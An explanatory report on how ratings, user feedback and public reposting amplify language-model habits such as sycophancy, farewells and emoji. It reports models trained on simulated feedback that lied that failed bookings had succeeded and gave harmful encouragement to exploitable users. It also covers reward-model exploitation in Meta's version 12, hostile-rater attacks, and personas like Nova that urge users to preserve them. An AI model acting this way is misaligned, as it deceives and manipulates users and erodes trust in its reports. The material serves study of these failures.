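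*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested the loop on the language model Qwen-2.5-1.5B. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 answers, a Bradley–Terry rule selected among them, and SFT on the selected answers produced the next model. Selecting for helpfulness alone made the answers less safe, and selecting for safety alone made them less helpful. When each choice used one of the two rewards at random, helpfulness and safety both held up. The share of distinct word pairs stayed near 0.60, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 under a single reward. Perplexity on other text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose to about 6 instead of 8 or 9.

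In their theory, if two groups of raters have clearly separate tastes and very many candidates compete, each group's favourites end up with a share equal to that group's share of the choices. *The Alignment Game* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which a model loses variety faster when its owner and the public fully agree.

When raters disagree, the result depends strongly on how many candidates they choose from. Suppose half of the raters prefer the metaphor by 60 to 40 and the other half dislike it by the same margin. With two candidates, the preferences cancel and the metaphor stays at 2%. With very many candidates, choices by the raters who like it multiply its share by about 1.5 while it is rare, and choices by the others multiply it by about two-thirds. The average is 1.08, so the metaphor spreads until it settles at 50%. If 55% of the raters like it, it eventually reaches 100%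 with two candidates but stops at 75% with very many. Disagreement between raters therefore does little to preserve variety when they compare answers two at a time.

Falahati and colleagues' image results suggest caution even with larger pools. When one target class decided 30% of the choices and another decided 70%, the final entropy of the classes (zero if every image belongs to one class) was 0.04. A 30–70 split would have given 0.61. The minority's class had almost disappeared. The theory does not predict this if the two tastes were as separate as it assumes.

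### A covariance that gives the direction

In the metaphor example, the pattern itself earned the reward. Usually an answer's reward depends on many things at once, and the pattern merely tends to occur in better- or worse-rated answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate the effect for this general case. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief, but their theorem holds for any measurable behaviour *g*. If training with a KL penalty runs to completion, the average of *g* changes by

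$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathrm{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

where the covariance and the average are over answers that the model gives to a prompt before this training. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the reciprocal of the β used here.) This is the selection term of the Price equation, with fitness proportional to *e*^(*r*/β).

Training shifts probability towards high-reward answers, so any behaviour over-represented among those answers becomes more common, even if it isn't the reason for the high reward. For example, if cheerful answers score well and goblins appear mostly in cheerful answers, goblins become more common even if raters are indifferent to them.

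For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, the change is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{\mathrm{E}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

where *p* is the behaviour's original share, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of *e*^(*r*/β) among answers with and without it. With β = 1, the metaphor gains 0.0196 × 0.5/1.01, or 0.97 percentage points, as before.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is zero when all answers have the behaviour or none do, because training can reinforce only what the model already writes. It is largest at *p* = 0.5. Under gentle training, the same reward gap moves a behaviour found in 50% of answers by about 13 times as many percentage points as one found in 2%.

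The direction of the change can depend on the strength of training. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. In a version with numbers added, half of a model's answers flatter the user and earn a reward of 1. The other half correct the user. Most corrections are clumsy and earn 0, but one in twenty is excellent and earns 3, so the average reward for a correction is only 0.15, compared with 1 for flattery.

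With β = 1, training raises flattery from 50% to 58%. With β = 0.5, it lowers flattery to 26%, because the exponential gives the few excellent corrections so much weight that they outweigh everything else. In the many-candidate loop, flattery is 58% after one round and 26% after two, so someone who measured only the first round would predict the wrong direction for the second.

Best-of-*N* sampling uses a reward model without any training. The model writes *N* answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so Shapira and colleagues describe each answer by its quantile *U*, the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher. The behaviour then changes by

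$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\;U^{N-1}\big)$$

An answer that outscores a fraction *U* of the model's answers beats the *N* − 1 others with probability *U*^(*N*−1). Any of the *N* samples could be that answer, so best-of-*N* multiplies its probability by *N* × *U*^(*N*−1). With *N* = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about 2.9 times as likely, and a median answer becomes half as likely.

The reversal can happen here too. In the flattery example, the share of flattering answers is 73% with two samples and 85% with four. It is only 20% with 64, because a pool that large usually contains an excellent correction and a pool of four seldom does.

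### From biased raters to a biased reward

The reward in these formulas usually comes from a reward model trained on people's choices. To trace a bias back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each pair and average this over all the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry rule describes the raters exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing answers minus the mean reward of the correcting ones.

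A real reward model will not match the raters exactly, but the difference in mean reward keeps its sign if the raters' bias is large compared with the model's error. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in every mixed pair, and the reward model's predictions all lie between 10% and 90%. Agreement then gets the higher mean reward as long as the predictions are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

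Agreement can beat correction in most pairs and still have a lower mean reward, so counting wins is not enough. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth is dangerous, such as confirming that a fatal dose is safe, and wins only 0.5% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs, but the reward model must score the dangerous answers very low to fit their near-certain losses, which pulls agreement's mean reward below that of corrections.

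However, the mean reward predicts the direction of change only for gentle training. With β = 10, training on these rewards reduces agreement very slightly. With β = 1, it raises agreement from 50% to 57%, because dangerous answers can lose only the small share they started with, while the mild majority keeps gaining. For strong training, the averages of *e*^(*r*/β) predict the direction better than the mean does.

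Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because it can feel more supportive, or because they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, models trained on ratings from people who asked the questions themselves should be more sycophantic than models trained on ratings from independent raters. Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture.

### How often rewards favour agreement

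Shapira and colleagues measured how common such a bias is using factual questions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with the model instructed to support the user and 64 with it instructed to put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

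The agreeing answers had a higher mean reward than the correcting answers on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The instructions may have changed the answers' tone as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth. In one of their prompt types, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is not a mistake. If the 30% to 40% figure includes those prompts, it overstates the problem.

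A second test avoids the special instructions. Shapira and colleagues sorted the prompts by which kind of answer had the higher mean reward, then ran best-of-*N* on ordinary answers from a separate model. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher mean reward and fell on the others, as the theorem predicts. This supports using the measured gap to forecast direction, though warm answers could still be scoring well for their warmth. The researchers also found more sycophancy in an RLHF-trained model than in the SFT model it came from, but this is weaker evidence because they compared only one existing pair, and the RLHF model was not trained on the rewards they had measured.

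### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If a reward favours an unwanted behaviour, the developer can subtract a fixed amount λ from the reward of every answer that shows it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level on a given prompt:

$$\lambda=\max\!\left(0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

They prove that the model trained with this penalty is the closest, in KL divergence, to the model that unmodified RLHF would produce, of all models that meet this condition. The penalty does not change the preferences among agreeing answers or among correcting answers.

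The formula gives a penalty of log 1.5 for the metaphor at any β, which is exactly the advantage raters had given it. The penalty for flattery is 0.33 at β = 1 and zero at β = 0.5, where flattery becomes less common even without a penalty. A developer who changes the strength of training therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. It holds average sycophancy steady, but sycophancy can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They tested neither version, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward made best-of-*N* answers less sycophantic.

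The hard part is detecting agreement, because the detector has to identify that the user is wrong and that the answer goes along with the error, perhaps only by leaving something out. Training against an imperfect detector also rewards any sycophantic answer that the detector misses.

### What the formulas leave out

These results all assume the next model learns its target distribution perfectly. If it learns the distribution imperfectly, a pattern can become rarer even though raters prefer it, as in the earlier example of 1,000 answers.

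The formulas also treat each prompt separately. Zhao and colleagues note that their results apply to a model that answers prompts if each prompt is analyzed on its own. But a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some prompts changes its answers to others. The formulas predict no change for a prompt that nobody rates, yet mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models spread beyond the personality whose answers had earned the reward.

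Raters may also change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), users' tastes shift towards what the model shows them, and the model can converge on any single answer that starts with a large enough advantage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers hostile raters, whose deliberately misleading choices can push a model away from what its users want.

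Finally, the formulas assume that the win rate is known exactly, and small errors in it compound over rounds. At a win rate of 60%, the metaphor's share after ten many-candidate rounds is 54%. If the true win rate is 55%, the share is 13%, and if it is 65%, the share is 91%.

Ordinary ratings give little information about a rare pattern. When 2% of answers contain the metaphor, only 3.9% of random pairs have it in exactly one answer. Measuring its win rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 9,400 rated pairs, or about 370 if researchers put the metaphor in exactly one answer of every pair.

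## Using ratings and behaviour from real users

A chatbot with millions of users can collect 9,400 ratings quickly, but users choose which answers to rate with a heart or thumbs-up. When researchers pay people to compare pairs of answers, they get a judgement on every pair.

Companies can collect at least six kinds of signal, and each may reward something that nobody intended:

| Signal | Who supplies it | What it measures | What it may favour by accident |
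|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A minority of users, often at the end of a task | Approval of one answer | Flattery, farewells, long answers over useful questions |
| Choice between two answers | Users whom the product asks, or volunteers on a comparison site | Which answer to the same request looks better | Length, formatting, agreement with the user |
| Heart or other emoji | Users in a warm mood, often in personal chats | Affection or gratitude | Cheerfulness and goodbyes |
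| Written comment | The few who take the trouble, often after a failure | A specific complaint or wish | The priorities of annoyed and articulate users |
| Regenerated answer | Anyone who wants another try | Dissatisfaction, or curiosity about alternatives | Habits from tasks where people want only one version |
| Continued conversation | Every user, without deciding to | Whether the user sent another message | Closing questions, and answers that left the problem unsolved |

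When users choose between two answers, both answers respond to the same request, which is an advantage. Users give thumbs and hearts to answers to different requests, so a phrase can look popular merely because it is common in conversations that people enjoy. Whether the conversation continues can be measured for every user, but continuing does not necessarily show approval, since a user who replies "No, that's wrong" has also continued.

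### Hearts for Meta's assistant

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot to earn more heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. They first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight this prediction had relative to rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a test with randomly assigned users, a moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a higher weight raised it by 28%.

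The 28% rise was from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The 9.7% gain is less certain than it appears, because Han and colleagues assigned users to versions but analysed prompts as if they were independent, even though one user can give many hearts. Correcting for this might make the 9.7% gain statistically insignificant.

The answers became more cheerful, and the model began ending conversations for no reason. It once replied to a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the higher one. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

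In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Keeping only the messages with hearts would double the share of messages containing the word to 1.4% after one round and raise it to about 2.9% after two. The higher weight raised the share by about that much. The match is partly luck, since other rewards also affected the result, but ordinary selection is enough to explain the goodbyes.

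Meta chose hearts because they correlated with continued use. Among new users, a heart rate ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. Enthusiastic people may simply be more likely both to give hearts and to return. Even if hearts caused people to return, the higher weight on hearts raised the heart rate by only 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

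### Fifteen versions of a character chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer project at Meta. Starting from Llama 3.1, the team developed 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tested the first seven mostly in-house before the public launch in July 2024, and released the other eight between August 2024 and April 2025.

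Users' conversations with each version supplied training material for the next. Software removed private and unsafe content, discarded near-duplicates and rebalanced the rest so that no character accounted for more than 3% of conversations. Annotators then ranked pairs of answers by how engaging they were, flagged needless refusals and formulaic phrases, and rewrote poor answers. Reward models were trained on the rankings. For each prompt, a model wrote several answers, and the highest-scoring one was added to the SFT data if it passed a threshold. A small round of DPO fixed urgent safety and style problems, followed by reinforcement learning. Users thus determined which conversations the model trained on, but most of the reward came from annotators.

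Training on prompts from conversations with the latest version, instead of earlier versions, raised the depth of engagement by 10.6%. The reward models also became less accurate on newer data. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from the last batch of that period, but on only 56% to 58% of those from the next three batches.

Each new version was compared with the current one in a seven-day randomised test, typically with 10% of traffic going to each. "Breadth" was the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all, and "depth" was the average amount of engagement among users who engaged. Seven of the eight released versions improved on both. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Pictures as well as better conversation contributed to these gains. Providing pictures on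 request raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9, and offering them unprompted contributed to a further 2.1% in version 10.

Version 12 was the failure, with breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and depth down 2.9%. Yet on user conversations, the reward model scored version 12's answers higher than those of its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On in-house conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had led the model to produce answers that the reward model could not score reliably. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning, although they base this limit on a single failure. Emoji use had also surged, but this began with version 11, one of the most successful versions, so emoji alone do not explain the result.

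### Why Meta did not train directly on user signals

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes, react with a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or comment. They chose not to use these predictions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

Feedback often arrives late. A user may leave a helpful clarifying question unrated and then approve the final answer, which trains the model that predicts thumbs ratings to score long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up when they are saying thank you or good night, so farewells and flattery score well. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict ratings by recognising the topic. The thumbs model's predictions also depended too much on the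 user's mood in earlier messages and too little on the answer itself.

Topic and earlier mood are probably the less dangerous of these influences. When training compares several answers to the same prompt, both are the same for every candidate, so they should seldom decide which one wins. A preference for farewells does decide between candidates when only some of them include one.

Nie and colleagues used only the predictions of whether users would continue and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and only as extra scores when ranking candidates for SFT. They cite version 12 as a further reason for caution. But training that version over-exploited a reward that came mainly from annotators' rankings, so this is a reason for caution about reward models in general.

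One of their experiments shows that a habit can grow without a direct reward. They removed all emoji from answers before the reward model scored them, yet the average number of emoji per answer rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model imitating emoji in earlier turns of the conversation. The covariance result of Shapira and colleagues suggests that emoji may instead have spread along with warm wording that scored well. Repeating the run with prompts that contain no emoji would distinguish between these explanations.

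### What an engagement gain establishes

Because Meta assigned users at random, the gains are good evidence that the new versions caused people to use the product more, at least for a week, but not that people were better off. If someone starts talking to a character every evening instead of twice a week, the engagement figures rise whether the character relieves that person's loneliness or replaces time with friends. They also rise if an answer is so unclear that the user has to ask again.

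Depth can even rise when a model drives people away, because it leaves out everyone who did not engage. If three users send 100, 100 and 10 messages, the average is 70. If a new version drives away the third user and changes nothing else, the average rises to 100. Depth should therefore never be used alone, although this effect is unlikely to explain the increases in versions 11 and 14, which also raised breadth.

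Some other measures did improve. Needless refusals in user conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%, and violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But version 7 scored only 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68% for the standard Llama 3 model of the same size. To establish a benefit to users, Meta would need to ask the same randomised groups, weeks later, about outcomes such as loneliness, sleep, or whether the advice had worked.

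### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings likely amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account describes a comparison model trained with every change except the new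 reward, so readers cannot tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small trial with users also went well, but it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was a poor check on a model that had just been trained to earn thumbs-ups. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

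The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would block a release over problems with personality or honesty even if the trial with users had good results.

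### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models over several rounds on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from users simulated by another language model. These users wanted emotional support, a booking, advice about a risky choice, or an opinion on politics. Within a few rounds, the models were encouraging drug use when the user wanted encouragement, and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

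In the emotional-support setting, Williams and colleagues then set up the training so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the rest appropriate advice. This would barely change an average over all users, and scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little.

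The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk the user out of making one.

Because the researchers designed the users to be exploitable, these results show what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. *PRISM-X* (2026) gives another reason for caution about applying them to real people. In its conversations, human users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic and became increasingly so. However, the study compared what users wrote, and people who do not flatter a chatbot may still reward one that flatters them.

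The heart experiment at Meta is a closer test, because real users supplied the feedback. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where some users may be vulnerable. But Han and colleagues report no results for vulnerable users specifically, so their study can't show whether the model treated these users differently.

### Whether feedback creates sycophancy

If feedback creates sycophancy, models should not show it before feedback training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this on 13 models from five families, ranging from base models to finished products. They added claims such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions.

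Counting changed answers can mislead. Suppose one model considers its own answer 8 times as probable as the user's suggestion, and another considers its own 98 times as probable. If the suggestion divides both ratios by ten, the first model changes its answer and the second does not, although both moved equally far. Yao and colleagues therefore measured two quantities:

$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{P(\text{own answer})}{P(\text{suggested answer})},\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap before the claim}-\text{gap after it}$$

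A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Base models already moved towards claims in the prompt, and they moved more for a professor's claim than for one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons in every model family on four sets of questions, and the direction was the same in the base and finished models in 196 of 200 cases. Much of the effect came from mentioning an option without endorsing it. Later training widened the gaps considerably, so finished models could look more resistant while giving the claims just as much weight.

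The results were different when the user objected to a correct answer by replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could do this task abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers in nearly every group of questions. Most finished models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

This habit was already present after SFT, before any preference training, so preference training cannot be its only source. Ratings could still have contributed indirectly, because SFT examples often include answers from older chatbots that people had already rated. DPO then reduced the habit in the Tülu 3 family, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. The study covers mostly small models and two-turn exchanges, and other 2026 work that Yao and colleagues discuss puts the main increase at the preference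 stage.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in the ratings. It used a model to grade how far each answer in three public collections of human preferences endorsed the user's claims. In HH-RLHF, whose raters were paid crowdworkers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. In Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries, they were 15.8% and 14.3%.

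Among pairs that were not tied, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, partly because ties were so common, but tied pairs cannot favour either kind of answer. Over many rounds of training, a win rate close to 60% can make a rare pattern common.

The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where the user was right, so much of it rewards appropriate agreement. The exceptions depended on who was rating. For mistaken moral claims, agreeable answers led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. This gives some support to Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people forgive agreement more readily when the mistake is their own. However, the collections also differ in their topics and instructions, and HH-RLHF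 had the larger lead overall.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using automated judges rather than these ratings. Some judges rewarded values such as supportiveness and social harmony, which the researchers chose because they were likely to encourage agreement. Others rewarded the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when trained with the first kind of judge and 36.9% with the second. The reward made a consistent difference, but most of the inappropriate agreement occurred with either kind of judge.

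In a separate experiment without any training, they placed a short profile of the user before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by seven percentage points on average. OpenAI also noted that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Feedback training is therefore one of several influences on sycophancy, and the evidence suggests it is more likely to strengthen the tendency than to create it. Base models already defer to claims, SFT can teach them to back down when challenged, and ratings then raise or lower both tendencies depending on who does the rating.

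### Hostile ratings

Some raters may want to damage the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* considers a company that pays people to choose bad answers on a rival's product. If a fraction φ of raters are hostile and follow their own reward *r̃* instead of the genuine *r*, then with very many candidates the next round is

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathrm{E}[e^{r}]}+\phi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathrm{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}\right]$$

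Whether the model keeps improving depends on the covariance between *e*^*r* and *e*^*r̃* over its answers. If the covariance is positive, the hostile raters' choices still favour good answers on the whole and the model keeps improving, but improvement is no longer guaranteed if it is negative. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* also develops attacks that flip a limited number of ratings to make the covariance as negative as possible.

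A small minority of hostile raters can have a large effect. Suppose genuine raters prefer answers without a catchphrase by 60 to 40, and hostile raters always choose an answer that contains it. When raters choose among very many candidates, hostile raters who make up 5% of the total keep the catchphrase in 15% of answers, and if they make up a third, every answer ends up containing it. With two candidates, often neither contains the catchphrase, so hostile raters can't favour it, and it dies out unless they make up more than a sixth of the total. Showing each user fewer answers is therefore a partial defence.

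Reference data also help, but only by dilution. If half of each round's training data come from a source without the catchphrase, its share in the 5% example falls from 15% to 3.7%. The paper proves a general lower limit on the average of *e*^*r* in the long run:

$$\mathrm{E}_{\text{reference}}[e^{r}]+\phi\,(1+\lambda)\,C$$

Here λ is the amount of user-selected data per unit of reference data, and *C* is the lowest covariance in any round. When *C* is negative, this limit is below the quality of the reference data, and adding reference data (a smaller λ) raises the limit without closing the gap. The paper concludes that reference data alone are not a sufficient defence. But the result shows only that reference data don't guarantee average quality at the reference level, since the true average could be well above the limit. Relying on reference data also dilutes the genuine preferences of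 honest users.

### What real use can reveal

Despite these problems, data from real users can reveal faults that benchmarks and annotators miss. Nie and colleagues discovered from live conversations that their model often replied in English to people writing in Hindi. Their reward model gave higher scores to English answers to Hindi prompts, so more training on its scores could have made the problem worse. After they collected examples of the failure and corrected the reward model, wrong-language replies on a difficult test fell from 75% to 1.5%. Live conversations also revealed endless repetition and overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", and they reduced both by more than half.

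User signals can also help a company decide which model to release. Across ten versions that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the average score from the heart-prediction model correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts after release. Using the score to choose between models is safer than training on it, because a model that has never been trained on a score can't have learned to exploit it. But the score measures only how much people like an answer, and a justified refusal can score low.

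Paid annotators usually judge someone else's conversation and follow guidelines that may be out of date. OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. User feedback was also one of the reasons the company decided, within two days, to withdraw the GPT-4o update.

Users can explain in written comments what a rating leaves out. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Some users found ChatGPT's praise merely irritating. Others tested ChatGPT by proposing deliberately bad business ideas or pretending to be someone else. People dealing with trauma or isolation sometimes wanted an affirming answer and found it helpful. One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT made the anxiety worse by supplying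 the illness statistics they had asked for. Reddit users who discuss flattery are not typical of all users, so we can't tell from these accounts how common each experience is, but a company can use them as specific cases to test.

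## Recognising selection through reuse, publication and imitation

A Reddit post about a chatbot's flattery may influence later chatbots even if the company never reads it, because public text becomes training data. People's choices about what to post favour some patterns over others, even though nobody rates the post.

When a model gives a striking answer, people save it, post it and argue about it. The posts, and articles about them, enter the training data of later models. Readers learn that such answers exist and start asking for them, and the pattern becomes easier to elicit. Anyone can observe the posts and the requests. Researchers usually have to infer whether a particular post reached a training set, because companies publish little about their data. They can measure whether a pattern has become easier to elicit, but to attribute the change to the posts, they need a comparison with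 a model trained without them.

Publication can select much more strongly than ratings. A user who picks the better of two answers can at most double a pattern's share. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 contains a strange persona, and that users post one in 1,000 of those but only one in 100,000 of the rest. The persona then appears in about 1% of posted conversations, a hundredfold increase. But posted conversations are a tiny part of what later models learn from, so the persona can become much more common on forums and still be rare in ordinary answers.

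### Nova, Stella and Sydney

In early 2025, the AI researcher Raymond Douglas argued that this kind of selection acts on whole personas. A language model can write as many different characters, and cues in the conversation influence which one it produces. Some users were meeting a character, often called Nova, that told them it wanted to keep existing and urged them to tell others. Douglas contrasted Nova with an imaginary character called Stella, which also believes it is conscious but denies it, and asks the user to delete the conversation and never speak of it. Even if models produce both equally often, only Nova gets into the news and the training data.

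Neither character needs a plan for this to happen. The argument also limits what we can infer from public posts. If users post one Nova conversation in 1,000 and one Stella conversation in ten million, readers will find 10,000 Novas for every Stella, even if both kinds of conversation are equally common. The absence of secretive personas from Reddit is therefore almost no evidence that they are rare.

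Sydney, a persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing search engine in 2023, seems to have gone through the whole loop. It became famous for its apparent sincerity and unusual attitude to people. Microsoft changed the product within weeks, and users could no longer reach the persona there, but its conversations were already on blogs, social networks and news sites. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, had 12 models write 4,536 animal fables with no standing instructions, Bing's long original instructions, or just the words "You are Sydney". Those three words were enough for newer models to imitate the persona.

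The original Sydney often repeated nearly identical phrases, probably because Microsoft had set the sampling badly. Nobody would have requested this habit, and newer models don't have the sampling fault, but Milička and Bednářová found the same repetition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it wrote as Sydney. They give only one example rather than a count, and chatbots often write parallel sentences anyway. Their collection would allow a better test, since it includes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, variants of which ran the original Sydney, as well as models trained after Sydney became famous. If models learned the habit from the public texts, the prompt "You are Sydney" should increase repetition in the later models but not in the earlier ones. A prompt with a made-up name would be a useful control.

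Sydney has become easier to elicit, but not necessarily more common, because someone still has to ask for it or at least supply the right cues.

### The spiral personas

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and recorded 115 cases in which a user reported having "awakened" a chatbot. These users then posted long texts by the chatbot's persona about consciousness, recursion and especially spirals. Many shared "seeds", prompts meant to call up similar personas in other people's chats, and "spores", files that preserve one persona so that it can continue elsewhere. Some of these texts were openly intended for the training data of future models.

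Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April. Nearly all came from ChatGPT, probably from GPT-4o, which had been available for almost a year by then. Lopez thinks an update on 27 March is a more likely cause than the flattering version that OpenAI released and withdrew a month later. Cases became less frequent in August, when OpenAI temporarily retired GPT-4o.

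Lopez estimates a total of between 2,000 and a few tens of thousands of cases. This estimate is fragile because the search could find only people who post. One reader pointed out that most people write little online, so the true number could be a million if the personas don't make their users more talkative.

The word "parasitic" was controversial. One reader objected that an account of replicating texts leaves out why people spread them. Someone who believes a sentient being is in trouble has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf. Another reader replied that the spread can be studied without settling whether the claims are true. Both can be right, but a prediction of which texts will spread has to include why people share them.

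Douglas's later post *Persona Parasitology* argues that what gets copied is the underlying pattern of information, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona can therefore sound entirely benign while the pattern that produces it spreads in a way that harms its users. The post also predicts that a pattern that depends on a long private relationship does better if the user stays well, whereas the spread of a manifesto aimed at training data doesn't depend on what happens to a person after they upload it. Spreading through training is slow, though, because each round has to wait for a new model.

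Douglas expected distinct variants to develop for different routes. He wrote that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Nobody seems to have published a systematic check of this.

### Spread or independent discovery

When two users have the same spiral persona, one may have picked it up from the other, or the same model may have produced it independently for both. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because ChatGPT has so many users; Lopez cites a figure of 190 million a day. If one in 100,000 of them reached such a persona without any influence from other users, there would be 1,900 cases, which is close to the low estimate.

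Some of the evidence favours independent discovery. Lopez reports that users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts and thought someone had stolen them. A reader who had collected odd outputs from earlier models showed similar material about recursion and self-awareness from 2023, long before the wave. The wave's sudden start and its cooling after GPT-4o's retirement also suggest that the model mattered more than contact between users. Shared vocabulary proves little by itself. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that talk of resonance and consciousness surfaced in ideas passed between AI agents largely regardless of the ideas' content.

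Seeds clearly have some effect, since about half of the few that Lopez tried on a later ChatGPT model produced a persona of the right kind. But a seed might only trigger a persona that the model could already produce. One reader compared it to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold but passes on hardly any information, because they could already fold that way. To test this, a researcher could give the same model many different seeds, along with equally mystical prompts that nobody had shared for this purpose. If they all lead to the same persona, the model supplied it, but if each seed leads to a recognisably different one, the seed carried information.

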